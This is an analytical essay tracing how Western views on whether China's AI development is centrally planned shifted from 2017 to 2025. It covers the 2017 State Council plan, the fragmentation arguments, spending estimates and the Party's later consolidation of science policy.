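# How Western views on whether China's AI development is centrally planned shifted, 2017–2025

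## The 2017 plan and its reading as a master strategy

On 20 July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 plan). It set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030, and the 2030 goal was to make China "the world's primary AI innovation center". Many Western officials, journalists and analysts took the plan as proof that China's work on AI was one coordinated national programme directed by Beijing. Critics of this master-strategy reading prefer the fragmentation reading, in which ministries, provinces, cities and firms pursue their own interests under a loose national slogan. Western opinion has moved between the two readings more than once since 2017.

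### What the State Council planned

China is a one-party state. The Politburo of the Communist Party, under Xi Jinping, sets the political direction, and the State Council and its ministries turn it into policy. Provinces and cities then carry out most of that policy with their own budgets. According to the British innovation foundation Nesta, provincial and local governments accounted for 59 per cent of China's public spending on science and technology in 2015–2016, up from 48 per cent in 2007–2011, and have significant freedom in how they carry out national science programmes. Private firms are not part of this hierarchy. The largest in 2017 were Baidu (search), Alibaba (online retail) and Tencent (social media and games), and all three had invested in AI well before the plan appeared.

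An English version was available within two weeks, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). DigiChina was a project at the Washington think tank New America that translated Chinese documents on digital policy. The main targets are these:

| Year | Level that China should reach | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
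| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading in theory, technology and applications | Over 1,000 billion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

The figures of 150 billion yuan (about 22 billion dollars at the time) and 1,000 billion yuan (about 148 billion dollars) are targets for industry size, not government spending commitments. The plan's chapter on resources contains no budget. Instead, the State Council told officials there to use existing funds and attract private capital, through financial support "guided by the financial administration and dominated by the market".

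Two of the plan's basic principles are in tension. Under "Market-Dominant", the State Council stressed companies' own choice of technical route and gave them the primary role in developing commercial product standards, while government was to plan, guide, regulate and support. Under "Systems Layout", it invoked the socialist system's ability to "concentrate forces to do major undertakings", an old Party formula for large state projects. Western readers could therefore quote the plan to support either a market or a command-economy interpretation.

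The State Council made the Ministry of Science and Technology responsible for advancing the plan, under a high-level coordinating body called a leading small group. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), by the analysts Paul Triolo and Jimmy Goodrich, describes how the ministry came to lead an implementation office with 15 other agencies. But its lead was partly nominal. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main economic planning agency, had wide discretion to give grants to AI firms, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued its own three-year action plan in December 2017.

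### Four questions inside "centrally planned"

Central planning, in the full sense, means that Beijing sets the goals, supplies the money, chooses the projects and directs the firms. Writers on China's AI policy often assert all of this at once, although the parts can come apart:

- Who sets the goals?
- Who pays?
- Who picks the projects?
- Who can stop or redirect a firm?

The 2017 plan is good evidence of the government's goals, since the State Council set them, though companies may also have influenced them. Baidu's chief executive, Li Yanhong, had advocated a national "China Brain" programme since 2015, and Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, thought that later government policy might to some degree reflect this lobbying.

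The plan favoured mixed funding but gave no amounts. The Ministry of Science and Technology was to run a new "megaproject" for basic theory and shared technologies, alongside existing research programmes, while companies developed commercial products. The State Council also promised to supervise algorithms and toughen penalties for data abuse, but these regulatory powers would not by themselves let an official order Alibaba to drop one line of research and take up another.

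### Who held the master-strategy reading

No known opinion survey measured how many Western analysts saw a master strategy between 2017 and 2019. The available evidence is a set of documents that make rather different claims.

Eric Schmidt gave this reading its best-known slogan on 1 November 2017, in a speech at a summit of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He was then chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and of the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon. CNAS later published a transcript as *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017). Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) reported his forecast that China would catch up by 2020 and dominate by 2030, and quoted him as saying "By 2025, they will be better than us". The dates are the plan's,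 but Schmidt presented the government's targets as a forecast and made the 2025 target stronger than it was. For that year, the State Council aimed at world-leading levels only in some technologies.

Schmidt was also making a case about American policy. He called catching up in AI the most important of his board's recommendations to the Defense Department, according to a report by the Pentagon's news service, *America in Danger of Losing Lead in AI, Innovation Board Chair Says* (Garamone, 2017). Press coverage then simplified the speech further. A Washington Examiner headline, *Google: China's military plans to 'dominate' artificial intelligence* (2017), attributed to the military a plan that the civilian cabinet had issued and that dealt mostly with industry, research and public services.

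Elsa Kania, a CNAS researcher and one of the plan's four translators, was more careful than her later reputation as a source for the master-strategy reading suggests. In *China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017), published in The Diplomat a few days after the plan's release, she called it an "attempt to formulate an integrated, whole-of-nation approach". She thought the attempt could succeed, but that state-centred industrial policy might have disadvantages and that the course of implementation "remains to be seen".

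Kania's longer report that November concerned the People's Liberation Army. She argued that China's leaders treated AI as a core element of national power, and that military-civil fusion, a national policy of sharing technology between civilian and military organisations, could let the army take full advantage of progress in private firms. She credited that progress largely to "intense competition" among Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent and to start-ups such as SenseTime. She added that the army seemed to have no formal AI strategy and that its leaders did not necessarily agree with one another. Her Chinese-language sources, which included plans, press reports, academic articles and technical papers, are a good basis for describing what officials and officers wanted.

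Gregory Allen used a different kind of evidence for CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019). He made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 and met diplomats, heads of military AI research organisations, think-tank experts and company executives. His judgments concern what China's leaders believed, above all that a lead in AI would matter for military and economic power. Such interviews can show that people near the top took the goals seriously, but they are weaker evidence of whether local officials or company employees did anything differently as a result.

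Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, argued in a 2019 essay that China had become a full-spectrum competitor to the United States in AI and might be winning. That could be true whether or not the plan was a master strategy. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who had once run Google's business in China, fits the master-strategy label least well. His 2018 book *AI Superpowers* describes the plan as a signal from the top. Ambitious mayors respond to it with subsidies and contracts, and entrepreneurs in brutal competition build the products. Lee expected China to do very well, which may be why readers often placed him with the alarmed camp.

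Some shorter policy papers were blunter. The Atlantic Council's *Artificial Intelligence FINAL Strategic Insights Memo*, which the Washington think tank wrote after May 2018, listed among China's advantages "an autocratic political system that can force government-industry cooperation". The memo thus held that the state could redirect firms, but its list gives no example. The same memo recommended a "whole-of-government approach" for the United States, and Kania, too, wanted an American "whole-of-nation strategy". Western authors described China in the same terms they used for what they wanted from Washington, and describing a unified rival made that request easier to argue.

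### The translators disagree

The plan's translators disagreed about its meaning. On 1 August 2017, the day their translation appeared, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) published three separate assessments in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*.

Rogier Creemers, of the Leiden Asia Centre, called the plan a legacy of central planning. He denied that it was a "moonshot", since the American Moon programme had one clear objective. The Chinese plan looked to him like a child's list for Santa, with little on how to reach the goals apart from spending money, and with some passages included only to soothe rival parts of the bureaucracy. But he noted that officials had used real political capital to draft it, and he expected considerable resources to follow.

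Triolo, then at the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Graham Webster, of Yale Law School, asked whose interests the plan served. They thought a "waning" Ministry of Science and Technology had helped shape it, using AI to stay relevant. They argued that government scientists and planners were unlikely to lead in substance, because private companies held the data and could pay for the best people. China would probably be among the world leaders in several applications by 2030, they wrote, but "it may not be a government plan that makes the difference".

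In the last of the three pieces, Kania wrote that an "extensive and detailed agenda, with sustained focus and significant funding" might enable China to overtake the United States.

All of the translators accepted that the goals came from the centre and that China lagged in chips and basic research. They disagreed partly over whether the plan's length and detail showed capacity or bureaucratic compromise, which was unclear from the text. The plan also gave no figure to support Kania's reference to "significant funding".

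### The Congressional Research Service as a gauge

The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of the US Congress, revised one report on military AI several times in these years. The editions roughly show what was widely accepted as true in Washington.

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* stated in its April 2018 edition that "most analysts" view China's "unified effort to develop AI as a unique advantage". In the January 2019 edition, the wording became a "unified, whole-of-government effort" with "a distinct advantage" over American efforts. That sentence is unchanged in the November 2019 and November 2020 editions. All four editions also describe Chinese investment in American AI companies as part of a "centrally directed effort".

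The wording is weaker evidence of a consensus than it looks. The claim about "most analysts" has no footnote. In the April 2018 and November 2020 editions, the nearest note supports the criticisms that follow and cites a paper from June 2017, a month before the plan came out. The sentence also presupposes that the Chinese effort is unified and reports only what analysts thought of its advantages. It probably remained through three editions partly because offices update long reports by changing only what is visibly out of date.

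The Congressional Research Service misreported the plan's funding in April 2018, when it told Congress that the plan involved "over $150 billion in government funding". The State Council had promised no such funding, and the figure evidently came from a target for the size of the industry. The January 2019 edition corrected this to a core industry worth 150 billion yuan by 2020. A smaller error remained as late as November 2020, when the report still said that China aimed for "world leading levels" of AI investment. The State Council had written of theories, technologies and applications, not investment.

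Later accounts also dropped earlier hedges. Kania had written of "potential structural advantages" that might follow from closer collaboration among industry, universities and the army. The Congressional Research Service cited her on the contrast with the United States, then stated that "few boundaries exist" among these groups and that the government therefore has "a direct means of guiding AI development priorities". But it also reported complaints that Chinese funding was inefficient and often corrupt, and that favoured institutes took too large a share.

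### How much the evidence could carry

Apart from interviews such as Allen's, the case that China had a master strategy rested on the text of its plans, their headline targets, similar plans from the provinces, and comparisons with earlier state projects.

A plan shows what a government intends, but finding out how it is carried out requires budgets, payment records, and cases in which a firm changed course because an official told it to. Little of this evidence was available. Triolo and Goodrich noted in February 2018 that the government did not publish its total spending on AI research, and they could only estimate that companies very likely spent more. They also found signs that funding did not match priorities. Officials had named advanced AI chips as a priority, but the state's flagship semiconductor fund had not invested in any Chinese maker of general-purpose processors, while more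 than $40 billion was going into memory chips and chip manufacturing.

The "national team" projects present the same difficulty. In November 2017 the science ministry assigned autonomous vehicles to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and voice to the speech-recognition firm iFlytek. Every one of these firms was already doing the work it was assigned, although the assignments looked like a government choosing projects and handing them out. Writers at New America suspected that officials were keen to take the credit.

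The plan's targets are even weaker evidence of central control. A fast-growing industry might have reached 150 billion yuan without a plan, so even complete success in 2020 would not have shown that the plan caused the growth. In the later retrospective *AI Policy and China*, DigiChina's editors suggested that the plan's drafters might admit that their targets were "educated guesses".

The provinces' response to the plan impressed many observers. By Nesta's count, more than 20 provinces had issued at least 30 AI policies by the end of 2018. These policies are consistent with obedience to a master strategy, but also with local leaders seeing a chance to attract firms and please their superiors. The plan itself had invited them to build local "AI industry clusters", as DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020) points out. Some announcements had little substance. Triolo and Goodrich could find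 no major resources for a new AI park in Mentougou district that Beijing's city government presented in January 2018. Some local governments and companies had also begun to plan for AI before the State Council did, as Jeffrey Ding observed in a 2018 report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Matt Sheehan and Jinghan Zeng later raised related objections.

Analogies could support either reading of the plan. Several American commentators spoke of a "Sputnik moment", which likens China to the Soviet Union of 1957, whose state programme had succeeded. Triolo and Goodrich instead cited Beijing's national pushes for the "internet of things" from 2008 and "big data" from 2013, both of which seemed to have petered out.

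None of this refuted the master-strategy reading. The plan was barely two years old in 2019, the implementation office existed, and the government had ways to tighten its control over technology companies if it wanted to. There was strong evidence about who set the goals, little about who paid and who picked the projects, and almost none about whether Beijing could make a successful private firm change direction.

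## The case for fragmentation, 2018–2022

Early in 2018, several researchers began to ask who was carrying out the 2017 plan. They concluded that it was mostly local officials and private companies, and that Beijing was directing far less than many Western readers had assumed.

### The plan as a wish list

Matt Sheehan made this case that February in *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018), an essay for the Chicago think tank MacroPolo. He began with high-speed rail, because observers tended to see the AI plan as another of China's great engineering projects. In a decade the central government had spent around $360 billion on 13,670 miles of track, more than the rest of the world combined. Central officials designed that network, and state-owned companies largely built it. Beijing had again announced an ambitious goal for AI, but private technology companies, and to a lesser extent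 universities, would have to do the work.

Sheehan thought the section on strategic objectives, which drew most of the foreign attention, was too abstract to guide a city government. It is 530 words long in English. A mayor could make more use of the section on tasks, which has 6,704 words and names hundreds of technologies that Beijing would like to see, from swarm intelligence to smart fisheries. Sheehan therefore called the plan a "wish list". He accepted Creemers's comparison with a child's list for Santa but thought Creemers underrated how well such a list could work. He argued that AI has so many uses that central planning is too blunt a tool for promoting it.

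Local officials respond to the list because the Communist Party evaluates and promotes them. The Party does not publish its criteria, but Sheehan reasoned that the State Council's endorsement had made AI a new way to stand out. Officials could offer subsidies, buy AI products for public services or host demonstration projects. The police in Beijing's Changping district, for example, spent 2.75 million yuan ($437,000) on person-tracking software for security cameras. A development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) into an AI venture fund and offered each firm that moved in 5 million yuan in research subsidies.

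He made exceptions for Beijing's support for domestic AI chips, its military directives and its naming of the "national team", which he considered much more top-down, although he too thought that the title mostly recognised existing work. He expected local efforts to far exceed all of these, and to waste tens of billions of dollars.

The promotion incentive is the least certain step in the argument. Sheehan inferred it from how the Party generally works and named no official who had been promoted because of AI. If officials do pursue AI because the Party controls their careers, Beijing still has considerable power, since it can shift budgets across the country by announcing a priority, even if no ministry chooses any of the projects.

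### Earlier plans, rival ministries and private firms

A month later, Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, listed the idea that China's approach was "top-down and monolithic" as one of four myths about its AI policy. Part of his evidence was that the city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the State Council released its plan. This suggests that Tianjin acted on its own initiative, but Premier Li Keqiang had already put AI into the government's annual work report earlier in 2017, so the city's leaders may have been anticipating Beijing's wishes.

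Ding's evidence on the ministries is stronger. In 2016, the National Development and Reform Commission, the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator jointly issued a three-year plan for AI. The 2017 plan put the science ministry in charge and did not mention the other three. Ding took this as a sign of infighting and saw a precedent in the long-term science plan of 2006. About 2,000 officials, researchers and managers helped draft it, and the quarrels between scientists and bureaucrats grew so serious that they became public.

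Ding also thought that the role of private companies distinguished AI from earlier state priorities such as biotechnology. Alibaba alone announced $15 billion of research spending in October 2017, while the government had put a little over $1 billion into domestic start-ups through guidance funds, which government bodies set up to steer capital into favoured industries. The figures are not directly comparable, because Alibaba's was a promise and also covered quantum computing, but they suggest that most of the money came from private companies.

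Ding still acknowledged central influence, writing that the government "actively picks winners" in AI. He reported that officials had discussed taking 1 per cent stakes and board seats in large technology companies, and that more than 35 such companies had set up Party committees in the previous few years. Officials might be able to redirect a firm through these channels, but he gave no case in which they had used them to change a company's AI research.

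Five years later, Ding was still undecided about whether policy was becoming more centralised. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, a June 2023 interview with the magazine Asterisk, he discussed a recent reform that gave the science ministry more say over the general direction of policy. He linked it to fears that foreign suppliers would cut China off, and accepted that one could read it as centralisation. But the reform also took the management of large research grants away from the ministry, which he thought might give scientists more influence. That depends on who took over managing the grants, because moving them to another central body would not have decentralised anything. Ding expected the "push and pull" to continue.

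### Zeng's figures

Jinghan Zeng, a political scientist at Lancaster University, tied these observations to fragmented authoritarianism, a theory that Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg proposed in 1988. It holds that policy in China's one-party state emerges from bargaining among agencies and levels of government. Lieberthal explained in *The "Fragmented Authoritarianism" Model and Its Limitations* that the reforms of the late 1970s had given scholars unprecedented access to Chinese government agencies. The scholars found that ministries and provinces tend to bend the policies they carry out towards their own goals.

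The theory of fragmented authoritarianism rests on research from long before Xi Jinping took power, and specialists disagree about how well it still fits. *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?* (Japan Forum on International Relations, 2021) examines this question using military-civil fusion as a test case. *Beyond Fragmentation* (Australian Institute of International Affairs) instead proposes "flexible authoritarianism", in which leaders set broad goals and let state bodies pursue them within unwritten limits.

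Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, argued that the provinces had acted first and that the State Council merely raised their existing initiatives to the national level. This went further than Sheehan's account, in which Beijing announces a priority and the provinces respond. Zeng cited a Chinese research firm's count of 11 provincial AI plans in 2015 and nine in 2016. These 20 plans came from 14 provinces, all of which published more after the national plan came out in 2017. Zeng thought that many of the later plans were old ones relabelled to attract central support.

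Beijing was also promoting AI before 2017, so the sequence is less decisive than it looks. Its 2015 "Internet Plus" action plan named AI as one of 11 emerging sectors. One of Zeng's examples, a Guangdong plan of February 2016, concerned "intelligent manufacturing" and came nine months after the central government launched its Made in China 2025 industrial strategy. Some of the 20 plans may therefore have been responses to earlier signals from Beijing. But Zeng also traced provincial AI plans back to 2009, and those are harder to explain this way.

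His best-known figures compare the national target for the core AI industry in 2020 with the provinces' own. Zeng added up the targets of the 11 provincial-level governments that had published one:

| Government | Target for core AI industry in 2020 (billion yuan) |
|---|---|
| Shanghai | 100 |
| Beijing | 50 |
| Guangdong | 50 |
| Sichuan | 50 |
| Zhejiang | 50 |
| Anhui | 15 |
| Hunan | 10 |
| Liaoning | 6 |
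| Jilin | 5 |
| Heilongjiang | 5 |
| Guangxi | 3 |
| **Sum of the 11** | **344** |
| **National target** | **150** |

Shanghai's and Sichuan's targets alone would have been enough to meet the national target, and the table leaves out mainland China's other 20 provincial-level governments. Other counts of the targets are higher, including the 429 billion yuan in Ding's 2020 essay for Nesta. Actual output was far lower. One widely cited estimate put the core industry at 57 billion yuan in 2019, about a sixth of what the 11 governments in the table had promised for 2020.

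### Poor coordination or eager compliance

Zeng took the inflated targets as a sign of disorderly competition. The central government had not divided the national target among the provinces, which all used similar tax breaks and subsidies to attract the same scarce engineers, investors and firms. More than eight local governments held AI conferences in 2018 and competed for the same few celebrity executives as guests.

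But officials may also have inflated their targets to show enthusiasm for a central priority. Ding's essay for Nesta quotes an analysis of Made in China 2025 funding, which found that local authorities overstated their funds "in order to signal compliance with central government policies". Sichuan's target is hard to take seriously under either explanation, because it matched Beijing's in Zeng's table even though Beijing had more than 20 times as many AI firms.

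The sums don't show which motive mattered more. Both explanations suggest that the central government could get provinces to make promises, but not that it could make provinces keep them. The State Council had set 150 billion yuan as a minimum, so the provinces were not defying the plan by exceeding it. The shortfall in output is even weaker evidence, because the national target was extremely ambitious. Ding had cited an estimate of about 15 billion yuan for the industry in 2017, so the State Council was asking for a tenfold increase in three years. Records of what happened to officials who missed their targets would be much better evidence.

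Zeng's investment figures may be a better guide to who was funding China's AI industry. Total financing fell by about a third, from 148 billion yuan in 2018 to 97 billion in 2019, and 336 technology start-ups closed that year. Such a fall would be odd in the middle of a national drive that Beijing was funding.

Zeng's argument was weaker when he concluded that China's AI effort was much less threatening to its competitors than many analysts claimed. How well a government coordinates its provinces does not determine how good its companies' technology is. He credited private entrepreneurs with the industry's rapid growth, and they could continue to succeed without coordination from Beijing.

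### What the provincial documents contain

Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, three researchers in Singapore, later examined the provinces' policies more systematically in *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2024). Their study is evidence in the dispute, though not an example of Western opinion. They collected 580 provincial AI policy documents from 2017 to 2022, then counted key terms and compared targets to trace how the provinces took up the national plan. They also used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that tend to accompany an outcome when there are too few cases for ordinary statistics. The conditions were the strength of a province's AI companies, the strength of its universities, its income per person and its political weight in the Party leadership.

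Judging by word counts, the national plan and the provinces' new AI plans had clearly different priorities. The national plan refers to international competition or competitiveness 14 times, national security eight times and defence 11 times. The provincial plans together refer to international competition or competitiveness 11 times, national security four times and defence 14 times, and most of the references to defence come from provinces with large military industries. When provincial officials wrote about competition, they often meant competition with other provinces. Anhui's government said a main reason for writing its AI plan was that other provinces already had them.

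Khanal and colleagues concluded that China's approach was not a coherent, well-coordinated national effort. The word counts support this only in part, because different levels of government would write about different things even in a well-run hierarchy. A provincial government is responsible for its local economy and has little reason to discuss rivalry with the United States, even if its leaders fully accept the national goal.

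By May 2023, 24 of the 31 provincial-level governments had issued a long-term plan citing the national one. Guizhou and Jiangxi responded within three months, while the city of Beijing, the country's leading AI centre, took almost six years. More capable provinces generally took longer, and the researchers suggest that these provinces were adapting the policy to their own needs. They suspect that some of the fastest governments chose to "copy and paste" the central text to show loyalty.

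If that is right, some places acted out of eager compliance and others out of local self-interest. But the explanation is the researchers' guess about motives, and their main result on speed rests on just four provinces (Anhui, Fujian, Guangdong and Shandong). The researchers' total for the 2020 targets, 432 billion yuan, is also partly an estimate, because they had to calculate 2020 figures for four provinces from targets for later years. Without those four, the total is 242 billion yuan, still well above the national target.

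### How much public money

Claims about vast state funding were central to the master-strategy reading, and the estimate that did most to spread them came from VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general. In July 2018 she estimated that spending on AI systems in China had been $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not say that the money came from the government or was for research, and her method is not public. Commentators nevertheless compared the $70 billion with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research. According to MIT Technology Review, the figure circulated widely in Washington although its origin was "something of a mystery".

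The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, published the first serious check on it in December 2019. Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, started from the finance ministry's accounts, which show that China's central and local governments spent 437 billion yuan ($63 billion) on civilian research and development in 2018. The accounts do not separate out AI, so the two researchers estimated its share from programmes that publish more detail:

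- **Basic research:** AI received about 1 to 3 per cent of grants from the National Natural Science Foundation, the largest funder in this area.
- **Applied research and development:** They searched the descriptions of 594 projects in the National Key R&D Programs. A strict test found 22 AI projects and a generous one found 85, from which they derived a share of 3 to 10 per cent of funding.

Applying these shares to the whole civilian budget gave an estimate of $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion. Adding a much rougher estimate for military research brought the total to between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion. Acharya and Arnold had only low to moderate confidence that the true figure was a few billion dollars, but moderate to high confidence that it was not tens of billions. Their estimate put Chinese spending in the same range as planned American spending for 2020.

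They also identified 48 guidance funds with a plausible interest in AI and combined targets of $628 billion. The enormous announced sizes of guidance funds had impressed many observers, but the funds as a whole had raised no more than a third of what they had announced, invested it over many years, and put most of it into other industries. On generous assumptions, the 48 funds put between $2 billion and $8 billion into AI businesses in 2018. Local governments had created most of China's guidance funds, so they are poor evidence of central direction whatever their size.

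A second study, *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* by Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020), was even more cautious. They could find only $138 million of civilian spending in 2018 that was at least partly comparable with American federal spending on AI research. They presented this as a lower bound and argued that no credible national total was possible, since the two best-documented programmes made up only about a tenth of China's public research budget. They also found that the much-quoted $15 billion for an AI fund in Tianjin did not appear to be an annual sum, to be meant for research, to come from the central government or to have been paid out.

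The two studies removed the factual basis for the largest claims about state research funding, but they did not show that the state's role was small. Neither total includes public purchases, such as the Changping police's software, or cheap land and tax breaks for AI companies. A government can also steer an industry through regulation while spending very little.

### Specialists and Washington

By 2020 many specialists had settled on a mixed account, in which Beijing set the direction and others decided how to respond. DigiChina described this as a recurring pattern of "top-down directives and bottom-up execution" and gave the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as an example. The science ministry and the city government set up the academy in November 2018 with backing from universities and companies such as Baidu and ByteDance. It gave leading researchers generous stipends and let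 them choose their own projects, except for topics on an unpublished exclusion list.

These arguments reached parts of the American government. Colvin and colleagues, for instance, worked at a federally funded institute under a contract with the National Science Foundation. But the arguments did little to change how officials usually described China's AI development. In November 2019 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by Eric Schmidt, said that China was investing more in AI than the United States, according to the South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought*, published a month later when the Georgetown estimate appeared. Zeng complained that decades of scholarship on China's decentralised politics had failed to change how the field of international relations saw the country. His example was the Congressional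 Research Service's sentence on China's "unified, whole-of-government effort", which was still in the current edition when his article appeared.

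## The return of the centralization argument after 2022

Some Western analysts concluded from a series of events that Beijing was taking back control and that the view of China's AI development as fragmented was out of date. Chinese regulators began punishing several of the country's largest technology companies in late 2020, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, the Communist Party took charge of national science policy in March 2023, and Xi Jinping called for self-reliance in AI in April 2025. However, these events are evidence about different parts of central planning, and some had little to do with AI companies.

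### The power to stop a company

Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan describe the crackdown in a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, at the last minute. They fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed in the United States. State bodies took board seats at some technology companies.

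The crackdown showed that Beijing could stop a private firm. It is weaker evidence that Beijing could direct one, because the cases concerned finance, market power and data security rather than the choice of AI research.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, "basically blocked" the wide release of large language models for the first eight months of 2023, according to Sheehan in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* (September 2025). Officials therefore controlled when companies could offer their models to the public, though not which models they built. Companies also had some influence over the rules. In April 2023 the regulator proposed requiring developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and outputs, which was effectively impossible. Chinese scholars objected in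 public, Baidu and other firms lobbied quietly, and the regulator issued a milder final version in July.

### Chips and models

The American export controls of October 2022 limited China's access to the graphics processors that companies use to train large models. Singer and Sheehan think the early effect was modest, because Chinese firms had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. But nobody knew this in late 2022, and the controls gave Beijing a strong security argument for taking charge of whatever China could no longer reliably buy.

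Central direction of chips is widely accepted, and Sheehan had already made an exception for them in 2018. MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* (2025), from a Berlin think tank that studies China, shows how much the state's role varies between layers of the technology:

| Layer | Leading developers | Main government support |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC | A national fund with three phases worth 683 billion yuan in total, plus local investment funds |
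| Software frameworks for building models | Baidu, Huawei | Promotion of Chinese frameworks, with development left to large companies |
| Models and applications | Alibaba and other large companies, start-ups, research labs | Local vouchers for computing power, support for open-source software, little direct subsidy |

The national chip fund dates from 2014, so the export controls reinforced an existing policy. The central government also did not always control the industry it funded. The fund's second phase was supposed to concentrate on China's weak points in the supply chain, but like the first, it spent much of its money on chip manufacturing. Tsinghua Unigroup, a high-profile chipmaker, collapsed. Huawei, which is not state-owned, now coordinates much of the work and has access to up to 70 per cent of SMIC's most advanced production.

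The most notable direct support for models is vouchers that typically cover 20 to 50 per cent of a start-up's computing costs. Local governments issue them, and the most generous, Shenzhen, offers up to 500 million yuan a year across all companies. The central government's role may be growing, since China launched a national AI investment fund with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) in January 2025.

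Chinese officials could also gain control over AI models by deciding who received scarce chips. That power was still limited in 2024, when Nvidia sold more than a million of its H20 chips in China and Huawei sold about 200,000 AI chips.

### The Party takes over science policy

In March 2023 China's parliament approved a plan that created a Central Science and Technology Commission inside the Party. CSET, the Georgetown centre that had estimated China's AI research spending, translated the plan into English as *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions*. The commission can "determine national strategic S&T tasks and major scientific research projects". It also coordinates national laboratories and the integration of military and civilian research. Provincial Party committees were to set up their own science bodies "according to local conditions".

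Naughton, Cheung and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System* that the new commission was much stronger than the groups it replaced. It was a Party body that could issue regulations in its own name, and it combined the work of several leading small groups. The State Council, which had issued the 2017 plan, was therefore no longer the main designer of science policy. Naughton and colleagues concluded that Xi was imposing "more centralized direction" after years of bottom-up experiment.

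They also describe how officials now organise priority research. The government names a target, usually a specific product, and puts a lead organisation in charge of a consortium of companies, laboratories and universities. The lead is most often a state-owned company or a research institute. One consortium for gallium nitride semiconductor devices has 21 members, including 11 companies, only two of which are private.

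This example comes from semiconductors. Central planning would be a fair description of China's AI development if its models were built the same way, but Li Zhe, a Chinese policy researcher whom Naughton and colleagues cite, considered the system generally unsuitable for innovation aimed at market competition. Naughton and colleagues counted as many as 50 national projects and hundreds of provincial consortia, with Zhejiang alone planning 50 between 2023 and 2027. Most organisational details are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this effort goes to AI.

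The Diplomat's *The Party Rules* (2023) predicted that the commission would seek "full and direct control" over research and industry in critical technologies. The prediction, made only months after the commission was created, was extrapolated from the growth of the Cyberspace Administration. MacroPolo (December 2024) confirmed that the reform had brought direct Party oversight, with the science ministry as the commission's executive office. According to Naughton and colleagues, other agencies received the project budgets that the ministry lost. The reorganisation is therefore strong evidence about who sets the goals and chooses the largest state projects, but it provides little evidence about private AI companies.

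### Three claims of central control

The boldest policy conclusion came from *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. Its first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI at least as good as people at every cognitive task. The commission described AGI development as a race, but none of the chapter's key findings mentions a Chinese AGI programme. The finding on models refers to "numerous government-led and ostensibly private efforts", which is hard to reconcile with a single national project. The word "ostensibly" suggests that the private efforts were not really private, but the finding names no company.

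The commissioners had better support for their broader claim that the Party was tightening control over research. They cited a reform of state laboratories that began in 2016, as well as China's atomic bomb project and its national research programmes of 1986 and 1997. The earlier projects show that China's government can run large technical projects, but not that it was running one for AGI in 2024.

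Adam Bartley, a researcher at RMIT University in Australia, makes a more careful argument in *China's AI Development Trajectory* (2025). He thinks decentralised development worked as long as Chinese companies could get foreign chips and other inputs. When American restrictions closed off that access, industry and local subsidies could not fill the gap. Beijing responded with securitisation, treating AI as a matter of national security and so justifying tighter central control. Bartley dates the shift to central coordination to 2022.

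The dates only partly fit his argument. He cites two policy documents as signs of the shift, one on data centres from July 2021 and one on AI applications from August 2022. Both came before the October 2022 export controls, although earlier American measures against companies such as Huawei could have prompted them.

Bartley's main example, semiconductors, is also ambiguous. China aimed to meet 70 per cent of its chip needs domestically by 2025 but had reached about 30 per cent by 2024. He links this shortfall to local governments putting economic gains ahead of national goals. But the central government had funded chips heavily for a decade, so their slow progress is weak evidence that decentralisation was the problem.

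Bartley describes China as a hybrid rather than a command system. In his account, local and commercial interests still drive ordinary sectors, while the Party asserts "vertical control" over technologies it considers vital. He counts all of AI among those technologies, along with semiconductors and advanced computing. Including all of AI is the most disputable part of his argument, because MERICS found far less direct state involvement in models than in chips.

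Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) that AGI has become a priority within an "increasingly centralized" planning system. He traces the term "general" AI from the research topics in the 2017 plan through a Beijing research institute founded in 2020 and city policies in Beijing and Shanghai to the State Council's AI policy of August 2025.

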